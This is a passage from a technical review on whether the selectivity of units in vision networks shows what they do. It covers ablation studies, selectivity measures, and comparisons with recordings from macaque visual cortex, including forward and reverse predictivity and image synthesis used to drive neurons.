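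It is less obvious whether D represents a single axis from wheels to faces or a mixture of two features that another unit helps to separate. The team favours the first interpretation for V1 and V4 neurons, because their activity varied smoothly and almost linearly between the two extremes. But they also found that features that excite one neuron often suppress others in the same area, just as wheels excite unit C and suppress unit D. We would expect this if neurons share a set of features in different combinations. Sparseness values do not show which interpretation is right. Even a clear preference for one feature would not show how the rest of the system uses the neuron's output, which requires evidence from ablation or a similar intervention.

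Suppression also makes it harder to compare neurons with rectified units. If unit D has no baseline activity and outputs zero whenever its total is negative, it responds with 7.1 to faces and 0 to everything else, including wheels. Its kurtosis is then 5.1, the same as that of a pure face detector, and its most activating images would not reveal that wheels suppress it. A neuron with the same two preferences and an elevated baseline would have a kurtosis of 2.0. This difference could partly explain why Tripp found network units to be more selective than IT neurons. Testing this would require measuring the units' totals before rectification, when suppression is still visible.

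## Does a unit's selectivity show what the network uses it for?

A unit's responses alone cannot establish what the network uses it for, because that is a causal question. For example, a unit may respond strongly to beds and weakly to everything else without the network using it to recognise bedrooms. Between 2018 and 2023, several teams tested such causal claims by removing units from trained networks, or by training networks to have less selective units. Their results appear to conflict, largely because the teams measured different kinds of damage.

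### How units get their labels

The idea that networks contain object detectors goes back at least to *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014). They trained a network to classify scenes, such as bedrooms and kitchens, and found units that seemed to detect objects, although they had not trained it to recognize objects.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the labelling. They used a collection of images in which annotations mark the pixels that belong to each of about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, textures and colours. For each convolutional unit, they found the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all image positions, and highlighted the positions above it. They then compared the highlighted area with the area of each concept, adding up both over the images:

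score = area both highlighted and labelled / area highlighted, labelled or both

A unit counted as a detector for its best-scoring concept if that score exceeded 0.04. In one network trained on 365 scene categories, 81 of the 256 units in a late layer were detectors, covering 40 concepts, according to slides from the team's *Network Dissection* talk.

A unit can pass the threshold and count as a "detector" even when most of the area it highlights lies outside the concept. If the concept and the unit's highlights each cover 0.5% of the image area, a score of 0.04 means that only about 8% of the highlighted area belongs to the concept, though this is still about 15 times the overlap expected by chance. If the concept covers 5% of the image area and the unit highlights the same amount as before, the same score requires about 42%. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changed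 the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

For units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that people could interpret consistently, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels as fitting, and 91% of the labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The method can only choose from its list of concepts, so a unit that responds to something else gets no label or a misleading one.

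In the main result, rotating the layer's axes at random reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by 80%, even though the next layer can undo such a rotation and leave the network's answers unchanged. This is good evidence that the labels reflect something particular about the network's own units, since most other directions through the same activity do not get a label. Two networks can therefore perform identically while one has far fewer labelled units than the other.

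### Selectivity measures that disagree

A label also depends on how the researcher measures selectivity. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several measures to the same AlexNet units, using the 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly. One was the share of a unit's 60 most activating images that belong to a single class. The 2014 study had used a similar measure and called a unit an object detector if the share exceeded 75%. Another was the class selectivity index, which the ablation studies also use:

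class selectivity = (m_best − m_rest) / (m_best + m_rest)

Here m_best is the unit's average activation for its preferred class and m_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for beds and 1 for everything else has an index of 0.5. Unlike kurtosis, this index depends on what the images show, so shuffling their labels would change it.

One unit in AlexNet's third-to-last layer looks like an excellent detector of monarch butterflies on some measures and a poor one on others:

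| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of the 60 most activating images that show monarchs | 98% |
| Class selectivity index | 0.92 |
| Share of all monarch images that are among those 60 | 5% |
| Share of monarch images that leave the unit at zero | 6% |

The unit's average activation was 39 for monarchs, and the index implies an average below 2 for other images. But its activation for individual monarchs ranged from 0 to 95. Gale and colleagues also found the threshold that best separated monarchs from other images, and more than 99% of the images above it were not monarchs.

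That last figure makes the unit look worse than it is, because only 1,241 of the photographs showed monarchs. If a unit exceeded its threshold for 90% of the monarchs and only 8% of the other images, about 98% of the images above the threshold would still show something else. Despite this high false-alarm rate, the unit could be useful to a later layer that combines it with others.

Selectivity measures can also give conflicting results for a whole layer. Of 2,239 units tested in the second-to-last layer, 1,487 had a class selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had more than 90% of their top 60 images from a single class. Depending on the measure, a researcher could therefore describe most of the layer's units as highly selective, or almost none.

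Gale and colleagues also tested a popular way of labelling units, in which an image generator produces pictures that strongly activate a unit and people say what they see. At least 80% of viewers saw a familiar object in the pictures for about 4% of the units in the last convolutional layer and 3% in the next layer. Only 59% of the output units, which each stand for a specific category, passed the same test, so the method misses many units whose function is known. When viewers agreed on an object, it matched the output unit's category 95% of the time.

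The team concludes that these networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers, but accepts that this depends partly on how strictly "object detector" is defined. A more cautious label for the butterfly unit would be that it responds to an unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes. Even that label describes only what activates the unit, not whether the network needs the unit to recognise a monarch.

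### Removing units one at a time

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks depend more on their more selective units. They used a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They set units' outputs to zero one at a time, for every image, and measured how much the network's error on test images rose. In the convolutional networks, a "unit" was a whole filter, so they set its output to zero at every position.

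If selective units were more important, a unit's selectivity would correlate strongly with the damage done by removing it. The correlation was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where removing selective units tended to do less damage. The negative correlation came mostly from the early layers and was absent in the later ones. In the ImageNet network, removing selective filters was no more harmful than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods based on highly selective units "may be misleading".

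The selectivity index could explain part of this result. A unit that responds to only one photograph has an index of 1, but removing it can affect the answer for only that photograph. A unit that responds with 10 to five of ten classes and with 0 to the other five has an index of only 0.38, although it separates the two groups perfectly. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that the index can miss information about several classes. They repeated the tests with mutual information, which includes this information, and got similar results. They did not test selectivity for features such as wheels, which could help in recognising many classes.

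In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the removals but measured accuracy for each class separately. In a version of AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered it by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points.

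Averaging across classes hides such losses. With 365 equally common classes, a 50-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.14 points (50/365), and small gains in other classes can make the drop even smaller. More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer caused a loss of over 10 points in at least one class, but no unit in the three layers shown reduced overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

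Picking the worst of 365 classes for each unit will turn up some large losses by chance, especially with only 200 test images per class. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions, which are fixed mixtures of many units. Removing these caused smaller worst-case losses than removing units did, so chance does not explain the whole effect. More selective units also tended to cause larger worst-case losses when removed. However, the team confirmed the earlier finding that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance for overall accuracy.

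Even so, a unit's selectivity was an unreliable guide to which class would lose the most accuracy. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on three copies of the network to predict this class from the unit's selectivity for every class, then tested it on two other copies. It was right for 38% of the units, and for 39% when it used the overlap scores from Network Dissection instead. Random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time, so selectivity carries real information about function, but predictions based on it were still wrong for most units.

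### Backup units and replacement values

Removing one unit at a time can also miss its function if another unit does the same job. Suppose units A and B both respond with 10 to beds, and a later unit signals "bedroom" when their sum exceeds 5. Removing either one leaves a sum of 10, so each appears unnecessary, but if both are removed the sum is zero and the later unit no longer signals "bedroom". *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) gives such redundancy as one reason the properties of single units may not explain a network's behaviour.

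Zhou and colleagues found signs that the network relies on several units to recognize a class. They removed units one at a time without restoring them, at each step choosing the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy for that class. Removing five units this way lowered accuracy for the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units had a negligible effect.

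Setting a unit to zero can also make it seem more important than it is. A unit that outputs 10 for every image carries no information about any of them, but training may have set later units' thresholds to account for that constant input. Setting the unit to zero could then do great damage, while setting it to its average of 10 would do none, correctly showing that its variation does not matter. Neither replacement is always better. Morcos and colleagues found that averages did more damage than zeros in their networks, perhaps because a unit that is silent for most images rarely takes its average value. A convincing result should hold for more than one replacement value.

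### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided removing units altogether. They trained networks from the start with an extra term in the quantity that training minimises:

training loss = classification error − α × average class selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The team trained 20 copies of each network at each setting. The table gives results for ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

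| Setting of α | Average class selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | About the same as ordinary training |

An index of 0.35 means that a unit responds about twice as strongly to its preferred class as to the others, while 0.12 means only about 1.3 times as strongly. The network could therefore lose most of its class selectivity without becoming less accurate, and a moderate reduction improved accuracy. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting tested, and at the largest setting accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell to about 25%.

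The networks might have kept their selectivity but spread it over combinations of units, where the penalty did not measure it. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combinations with the highest class selectivity. Even these became less selective as the penalty increased, although those in the last two convolutional layers changed little. The penalty therefore did more than move selectivity from single units to combinations.

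These results show that a network can classify images well without strongly class-selective hidden units, but an ordinary network may still use the selective units it has. A network trained under the penalty can learn another solution, whereas a trained network that loses its bed unit has only its remaining units to work with. This is why Zhou and colleagues could find units that mattered for particular classes, while Leavitt and Morcos could train accurate networks with little class selectivity.

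A unit's depth in the network and the stage of training explain more of the disagreement. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) studied ResNet-50, which has four blocks of layers, during and after training on ImageNet. In the trained network, they removed units cumulatively, either starting with the most selective or in random order. Random removal did more damage in the first three blocks, but removing the most selective units first did more damage in the last.

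Selectivity in the first three blocks rose sharply during the first pass through the training images, then fell within a few more passes. Removing selective units from these blocks did more harm early in training than later, most clearly in the third block. A strong penalty on selectivity lowered the network's accuracy when applied from the start but had little effect when introduced after the first pass. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that many selective units in these blocks are remnants of an early stage of learning. However, a strong penalty could also disturb an untrained network in other ways, and a mild one made little difference even from the start. Still, the removal results show that a unit's label can be correct even if removing the unit from the finished network does little harm.

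### Interpretability studies of newer networks

All the networks in these experiments except the handwritten-digit network were convolutional, so the exact figures may not carry over to the vision transformers now in wide use. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared six vision transformers, testing sparse-autoencoder features instead of units. Two of the transformers had learned from labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which are trained on broad data for many uses. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text.

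Participants saw pictures that strongly activated a feature, with the active regions marked. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image, and others described the feature in words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the larger network trained on labelled photographs scored 86, while the four foundation models of similar size scored between 71 and 80. Descriptions of the foundation models' features also fitted the pictures less well and agreed less from person to person.

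People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest score on the clicking task. This matters for any label based on a researcher's impression of a unit's top images.

Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in an earlier test, in which people see the images that activate a feature most and least, then choose which of two new images activates it. They replaced the most activating images with ones from the middle of the range, which should have reduced participants to guessing. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, evidently because the least activating images helped them eliminate the wrong answer. ResNet-50 had scored higher on the original test, 83% to 80%, but the transformer's score was further above its baseline, by about 26 points to ResNet-50's 23.

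The study found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance on three visual tasks, and the team concludes that greater capability does not explain the gap. Six models are too few to establish this. The correlations with image classification and with dividing an image into labelled regions were all negative, the strongest at −0.77, so a trade-off remains possible.

For each of 559 images, the team chose the three features with the largest estimated contribution to the output of a classifier trained on top of the model. Participants described what activated these features, but nobody tested whether removing a feature had the effect its description would suggest. Issa, Liu and Klindt (2026), in *AutoPsych*, propose replacing the participants with models of human similarity judgements. Their test measures whether a unit's most activating images look alike, so it also concerns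 what activates a unit, not what the unit does. The Network Dissection team's project page describes an earlier follow-up, from 2020, on the causal role of units.

### Silencing patches of inferotemporal cortex

Recordings from the brain also don't show what a neuron's activity is used for. IT activity predicts which objects a monkey will confuse, but it could do so even if the monkey's decisions depended on activity elsewhere. To show that IT contributes to those decisions, researchers have to change its activity and observe whether the monkey's behaviour changes.

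The coarsest intervention is to remove an entire area. *Dissociation between area TE and rhinal cortex in accuracy vs. speed* describes monkeys without area TE, one of the two main divisions of IT, classifying images that blend cats and dogs. Such experiments can show that an area matters but not which of its neurons do. Smaller interventions worked best in clusters of face-selective neurons. Afraz, Boyden and DiCarlo (2015) suppressed such clusters with light or drugs and found that they have a causal role in telling male from female faces (*Optogenetic and pharmacological suppression of spatial clusters of face neurons*).

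In *Selective behavioral deficits from focal inactivation of primate inferior temporal (IT) cortex*, Rajalingham, Lee and DiCarlo (2018) extended the approach to objects in general. They injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, at 25 sites in two monkeys. Each injection affected a region about a millimetre across. In each trial, the animal saw an image of an elephant, bear, dog, chair or plane for 100 milliseconds and then chose between two of these objects. The object's view varied across images, so the animal could not rely on a fixed picture.

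Performance fell by an average of 0.2 on d′, a measure of how well the animal distinguishes two objects, where guessing scores 0. For a monkey with no bias towards either answer, this would lower accuracy from 84% to about 82%. Performance did not drop in otherwise identical sessions without the drug.

The losses were concentrated in certain pairs of objects. On an index that is 0 when all the tasks suffer equally and 1 when only one does, the average was 0.71. Noise can make small losses look uneven, but when the team simulated uniform losses, the index values were significantly lower. The losses were still less concentrated than they would be if each site served only one task.

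In the full study, *Reversible Inactivation of Different Millimeter-Scale Regions of Primate IT* (Rajalingham and DiCarlo, 2019), the tasks that suffered when a region was silenced could be predicted from how well its neurons distinguished the objects. Sites closer together also produced more similar deficits.

Selectivity does help predict what a whole patch of IT cortex is used for. This is consistent with the weak results for single network units. Nearby IT neurons tend to respond similarly, so silencing a patch probably removes many neurons that could substitute for one another. That is closer to removing a network's ten most important units for a class than to removing one.

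A patch this size contains tens of thousands of neurons, and the deficit is their combined effect. Suppose 60% of them respond more to dogs than to bears and the rest respond more to bears. Silencing them all might impair the choice between dogs and bears, but the result would be the same whether every neuron contributed a little or only a tenth of them contributed. Nor would it show whether a particular neuron contributes by responding to snouts, fur or something else. These experiments therefore cannot be used to check claims about what a single network unit does, because even if the unit closely matches an IT neuron, that neuron's own contribution to behaviour is unknown.

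Even if a neuron's contribution were known, a unit with matching responses might not make the same one. What a neuron or unit does depends on its outgoing connections as well as its responses, and those connections can differ even when the responses match. A unit could therefore match an important neuron's responses perfectly and have no effect on the network's output.

Researchers can also compare the causal effects of damage, which a match in sparseness or size tuning does not test. Rajalingham and colleagues did this with versions of AlexNet whose units had positions on a simulated sheet of tissue. Training encouraged units with similar responses to lie close together, as in IT. The team then silenced groups of neighbouring units and measured the resulting errors. These networks reproduced the relationship between the size and the concentration of the monkeys' deficits slightly better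 than networks with shuffled positions. This small difference is only weak evidence that the organised networks work like IT.

### Testing a causal claim directly

For a claim about what a network uses a unit for, the best evidence comes from the network itself, where researchers can change any unit and repeat the test without harming an animal. The claim that a network uses a certain unit to recognise bedrooms by detecting beds makes several predictions. The first is that removing the unit should reduce accuracy on bedrooms more than removing a comparable one:

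specific effect = loss on bedrooms without this unit − average loss on bedrooms without a comparison unit

The comparison units should come from the same layer and have weights of similar total size, because Zhou and colleagues found that this total also predicted how much damage removing a unit caused. The researcher should name the affected class in advance, since the worst of 365 classes will often show a loss by chance, and should test that class on images that were not used to label the unit.

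A loss of accuracy on bedrooms would still not show that the unit contributes by detecting beds, since it might respond to pillows or curtains instead. If the label is right, removing the unit should do more damage on bedroom photographs that show a bed than on those that don't. Editing only the bed out of a photograph would be a stricter test, provided the editing itself does not disturb the network. Raising the unit's activity should also make the network more likely to classify an image as a bedroom, at least when the image is already ambiguous.

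If removing the unit has no effect, the researcher should remove it together with other units that respond to beds before concluding that the network does not use it. If removing the group has a large effect but removing each unit alone has none, the result would support a claim about the group but would not justify calling any one unit the network's bed detector.

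## Do neuron-by-neuron comparisons give stronger evidence?

Relabelling the images leaves histograms of selectivity and sparseness unchanged because a histogram does not record which image produced which response. Comparing a unit with a neuron image by image keeps that information. Suppose a unit's responses to a face, a chair and a tree are 8, 1 and 0, and a neuron fires 20, 5 and 2 spikes per second to the same pictures. Their correlation is almost 1. If we swap the labels "face" and "tree" for the unit alone, the correlation drops to −0.71.

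A high correlation is therefore evidence that the unit and the neuron respond most strongly to the same images, but it does not show what those images have in common. If every face in the test set has hair and nothing else does, a face neuron and a hair unit can correlate perfectly. Telling them apart would require more images, such as a bald head or a wig on a stand.

### One unit for each recording site

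The simplest comparison pairs one unit with one neuron. In *Single units in a deep neural network functionally correspond with neurons*, Arend, Han and colleagues (2018) tried this with 14 networks. They used electrode recordings from 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT, made while macaques viewed 2,560 greyscale pictures of objects from eight categories. For each site, they searched the whole network for the unit whose responses correlated best with the site's.

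In the highest-scoring network, NASNet-large, the median of these best correlations was 0.62 for V4 and 0.43 for IT. Squaring them shows that the best unit accounts for about 39% of the variance at a typical V4 site and 19% at a typical IT site.

Searching through so many units will turn up some correlation by chance. Among a million units with random responses, the best would have a correlation of about 0.10 with a given site over 2,560 images, and about 0.55 over 64 images. The observed values are well above 0.10, so chance alone does not explain them. But the team chose and scored each pair on the same images, which favours networks with more units. They also note that each electrode site picks up one to three neurons, so a match may be with a small group of cells.

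Arend and colleagues then tested whether the pairs share information about objects. They trained a classifier to read an object's category from the matched units and applied it, without retraining, to the IT recordings. The classifier was right 38% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. This is evidence of shared category information, which a match in sparseness could not provide. However, the matched units were scattered across many layers, so no single layer corresponded to IT.

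### Shapes designed for neurons

Neurophysiologists have designed some image sets to test a specific idea about what neurons encode. Showing such a set to a network tests the same idea there. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, borrowed 362 stimuli from an earlier study of V4: 51 simple shapes, most of them at several rotations. Many V4 neurons respond to a certain curvature at a certain position on an object's outline, such as a sharp point at the upper left. The standard description of such a neuron multiplies two bell curves:

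response to a point on the outline ∝ exp[−(c − c₀)² / 2s²] × exp[−(θ − θ₀)² / 2t²]

Here c is the curvature at that point and θ is the point's angle around the shape's centre. The neuron responds most strongly to curvature c₀ at angle θ₀, and s and t set how far curvature and angle, respectively, can depart from these values before the response falls.

The team fitted this description to AlexNet's units and to 109 V4 neurons, and scored each fit by the correlation between fitted and actual responses. From the second layer onwards, the median unit scored somewhat higher than the median neuron. But neurons' responses vary from trial to trial, and after a correction for this variation, the median neuron scored higher than the median unit in any layer.

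Two controls make the result more convincing. In an untrained AlexNet, only 14% of units scored above 0.5, and none reached the top of the range found in V4 and the trained network. The team also shuffled each unit's responses across the shapes. Before shuffling, 99% of units scored above 0.07, and afterward 99% scored below it. The fit therefore depends on training and on which shapes drive a unit.

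This comes close to validating a label. "Responds to a sharp point at the upper left" is precise enough to predict responses to hundreds of shapes, and neurophysiologists developed the description before AlexNet existed. But the label covers only simple white silhouettes. In AlexNet's fully connected layers, these shapes produced only a third to a half of the response range that photographs did, so curvature may be a small part of what drives those units. Many units in the second layer also changed their preferences when the shapes moved, unlike typical V4 neurons. Units with stable preferences were more common elsewhere in the network.

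Kalfas, Vinken and Vogels (2018), in *Representations of regular and irregular shapes by deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, made a similar comparison for IT. An earlier team had recorded 119 IT neurons while showing 64 shapes. The shapes were regular, irregular and complex, or irregular and simple with either curved or straight edges. Kalfas and colleagues showed the same shapes to AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19. For each of the 2,016 possible pairs of shapes, they calculated how differently IT responded to the two, did the same for each network layer, and correlated each layer's differences with IT's.

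The correlation peaked at about 0.6 in the deep convolutional layers, close to the limit set by the small sample of neurons. In untrained networks it was about 0.4. The networks were trained on photographs, not on such silhouettes, so the match is unlikely to depend on peculiarities of their training images. In the last layers of the VGG networks, the correlation fell to roughly the level of the first layer, although human judgements of the shapes' similarity matched the last layers best.

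The match supports the claim that shapes with similar responses in inferotemporal cortex also have similar responses across the whole layer, but it does not support a label for any particular unit. A random 10% of the active units in AlexNet's best layer gave about the same correlation as all of them, and rotating the layer's axes would not change the distances between shapes.

### Predictive mapping and the units it ignores

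Most comparisons with IT now use a predictive mapping, which lets the researcher combine many units to reproduce one neuron. In the usual linear form:

predicted response of a neuron = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + constant

Each u is one unit's response to an image, and each w is a fitted weight. The score is usually the share of the neuron's explainable variance that the prediction captures on new images. Superposition can lower this score even when two systems represent the same features. The fit can also give a high score to a network that is largely unlike the brain.

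Suppose a layer has three units, one for faces, one for wheels and one for stock-photo watermarks. One neuron responds to both faces and wheels, and another is excited by faces and suppressed by wheels. Weights of (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) predict the two neurons perfectly. The watermark unit has no counterpart in the brain, but its weight is zero, so it does not affect the score. Adding a thousand more such units would not change the score either, provided there are enough images to fit the weights.

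A high score is therefore evidence that the layer contains the information in the recorded neurons, but much weaker evidence about individual units. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* tests this directly with human brain imaging. The team removed every category-selective unit from a layer and used the remaining units to predict activity in brain areas selective for faces, bodies and places, then tried the selective units alone. They concluded that the selective units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the brain's responses, so a good prediction of a face area does not confirm that any unit is a "face unit".

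Limiting how many units the fit can use makes the comparison better at distinguishing between networks. In *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization*, the researchers selected a fixed number of units for each neuron before fitting the weights. A network with random weights predicted V1 neurons nearly as well as a trained one only when the fit could use hundreds of units. With few units, the trained network had a clearer advantage. Evidently, regression can approximate a V1 neuron's responses by combining enough random units.

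### Predicting the network from the brain

Researchers can detect a unit like the watermark detector by using neurons to predict units. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) introduced this as a second test that a brain-like network should pass. In the example, the two neurons predict the face and wheel units perfectly and the watermark unit not at all, so the average score is 67%, compared with 100% when units predict neurons.

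The recordings came from 288 sites across IT in two macaques, according to Muzellec and Kar's conference abstract *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025). The animals viewed 1,320 images while performing 45 tasks, each of which required telling two objects apart. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the ten objects, including a bear, a face, a car and a chair, and mentions another 300 images that showed the objects as outlines, drawings and other variants.

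Networks that explained about 50% of the variance in IT often contained units that IT activity could not predict. This asymmetry appeared in AlexNet, Inception-v3, a ResNet and a vision transformer. Predictions between monkeys were symmetric, and Muzellec and Kar conclude that the asymmetry between networks and brains reflects a real mismatch.

Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give scores from another data set, with 168 IT sites and 3,200 images. In a ResNet-50 that had learned without labels, IT explained only 12% of the variance of the average unit. They combine the forward score F (units predicting neurons) and the reverse score R in a single index:

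combined score = 2FR / (F + R)

The network's combined score was about 20%, which implies a forward score of roughly 60%, five times the reverse score.

Sampling could explain part of this gap. Researchers can use all of a network's units as predictors but only a few hundred of the many neurons in IT, and more predictors generally give better predictions. Two monkeys' neurons may predict each other about equally well, but that does not rule out a sampling effect, because both samples are small. A better test uses the same IT sites to predict both another monkey's neurons and the network's units. If the sites predict the neurons well but the units poorly, the units probably vary in ways that IT does not, since the second monkey's neurons are a separate sample of IT.

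A high reverse score can also be misleading, so the two scores are informative only together. Kostousov and colleagues added a training term that concentrated the variation in a layer's responses into fewer dimensions. The reverse score rose from 12% to as much as 29%, and the combined score from about 20% to 31%. They describe the loss in forward prediction as modest, but their formula implies that the forward score fell to about 33%. In an extreme case, a layer whose units all copied one feature found in IT would have a perfect reverse score but predict most neurons badly.

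### What shared and unshared units reveal about labels

Reverse prediction scores each unit in a layer by how well IT predicts it, so researchers can rank the units. Muzellec and Kar compared the 10% that IT predicted best with the 10% it predicted worst. The best-predicted units more accurately predicted which objects monkeys and people (80 participants) found hard to tell apart. Neurons that another monkey's IT predicted well were also better at predicting human behaviour.

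The features that IT shares with a network may also be the ones that networks share with one another. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* reports that, among 162 models, those with more "universal" dimensions (ones that recur across models) predicted macaque IT more accurately (r = 0.74). Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, suggests how this can be true even though so many units are unpredictable. A few shared dimensions may account for most of the variance, while many model-specific dimensions each account for little. Comparisons that weight dimensions by variance would barely reflect the model-specific ones.

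If a researcher labels a unit "dog" and IT responses predict its activity well, then some weighted sum of those responses rises and falls with the unit's activity across the test images. This is evidence against labels for features that don't affect IT responses, but it doesn't distinguish "dog" from "fur" if most of the furry things in the images are dogs. It also doesn't show that any single neuron behaves like the unit, because the prediction may combine hundreds of sites.

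A low score means only that recordings from IT can't be used to check the label, which may still be correct. Sorting the units first would therefore show which labels a comparison with IT could help to check.

The link with behaviour does not show which units the network relies on. A test that takes little compute would be to remove either the best-predicted units or an equal number of the worst-predicted ones, with outgoing weights of similar size, and compare the loss of accuracy.

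### Mappings that relate one animal to another

One-to-one pairing is too strict, since even two healthy brains differ in their number of neurons, but a very flexible mapping can make different systems look alike. It is hard to decide in the abstract how much flexibility to allow, so Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose to base the choice on measurement. They define the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of functions that maps responses between animals as accurately as possible. A model then has to match an animal in both directions under the same functions.

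They first looked for this class in a simulated population, made up of copies of AlexNet that had started from different random weights. Linear regression predicted one copy's responses from another's only moderately well in the middle layers. The cause was the activation function, which turns a unit's total input into its output. These networks used a smooth version of rectification:

output = ln(1 + e^input)

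Suppose a unit in one copy receives inputs of −2, 0 and 2 for three images, and a unit in another copy receives 2, 0 and −2. A straight line relates the two sets of inputs. After the activation function, the outputs are 0.13, 0.69 and 2.13 in the first copy and 2.13, 0.69 and 0.13 in the second, and no straight line relates them. Thobani and colleagues therefore undo the activation function, fit a linear mapping to the recovered inputs, and apply the activation function again. This method predicted responses much better than plain regression, and a far more flexible seven-layer network did not do substantially better.

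They also checked whether each method could tell layers apart:

specificity = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

Here a is the average difference between copies of the same layer after mapping, and b is the average difference between that layer and other layers. If, hypothetically, a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, specificity is 0.75. A mapping too strict to align two copies of one layer might give an a of 0.6 and a b of 0.9, for a specificity of 0.33. A mapping flexible enough to align almost anything might give an a of 0.15 and a b of 0.4, for a specificity of 0.63. In the simulations, the new mapping scored higher than soft matching, linear regression and the seven-layer network.

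This result is useful for interpretability because the best mapping revealed part of the mechanism, the shape of the activation function. Thobani and colleagues also applied the approach to mouse recordings and human brain imaging, and report accurate predictions that still separated brain areas. Extending it to IT would require recordings from enough macaques to establish which functions relate one animal's IT to another's. Even then, passing the test would show that a layer resembles IT as closely as another animal's IT does, but not what either represents.

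In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) also judge models against brains. They examine how alignment varies across brain regions and argue that these patterns expose limits in current models.

### Using a network to drive neurons

A model that predicts a neuron's responses to ordinary photographs may have found the features that drive the neuron, or only others that tend to occur with them. A harder test is to use the model to design images that should produce a particular response, then show them to the animal. In 2019, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo did this in macaque V4 with images synthesised using a deep network. In *Machine Learning Optimizes Images for Stimulating Monkey Neurons*, Williams described this and a companion study as ways to generate abstract images that activate chosen cells. Feather and colleagues cite such work as evidence that a model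 that reliably predicts a system can also be used to control it.

Later results show that accurate prediction does not guarantee control. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained version (the robust network). The team recorded from face patches in two macaques and fitted both networks to the responses to 800 photographs. At many sites, the two networks predicted responses to new photographs almost equally well.

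The team then chose five reliable sites in each animal. For each site and network, they took ten photographs and altered each in 11 steps that the network predicted would lower or raise the site's firing. The correlation between predicted and actual responses averaged 0.86 for the robust network and 0.47 for the standard one in the first monkey, and 0.71 and 0.31 in the second. When the team made images for which the networks predicted opposite responses, only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the recordings.

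The altered images suggested different labels for the same sites. The robust network's images emphasised the contours of faces, while the standard network's emphasised textures such as hair and fur. Predictions on natural photographs could not separate these accounts, but tests with the synthetic images favoured the contour account. This is more direct evidence about what the sites represent than any correlation on a fixed set of photographs, though it comes from ten carefully chosen sites in regions specialised for faces. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes how leading models that had appeared to predict brain activity equally well diverged in a similar way.

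*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* offers an explanation. Natural images vary a lot along some feature dimensions and very little along others, so fitting a model to photographs barely constrains its weights on the second kind. Suppose a neuron's response equals feature 1, which has a standard deviation of 10 across photographs, while feature 2 has a standard deviation of 0.1. A model that predicts feature 1 plus five times feature 2 still has a correlation of 0.999 with the neuron across photographs. But changing an image by one unit in the direction that most increases the model's prediction raises that prediction by 5.1 and the neuron's response by only 0.2.

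The theory also addresses the finding that some models that cannot produce effective images can still predict which of another model's images will work. A model that fails to control a neuron may therefore still have learned something about it. In the example, the model has the right weight on feature 1, so it would correctly predict the effect of images that change only that feature.

### Taking a small model apart

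If a model of a neuron is small enough, researchers can examine how it computes its prediction. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) built a 60-million-parameter network to predict V4 responses, alternating between training and new recordings to improve it. This network outperformed its competitors by more than 30%, according to Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain*. They then compressed it into separate models with roughly 12,000 parameters each and comparable accuracy. They also found strong compression for V1 and IT.

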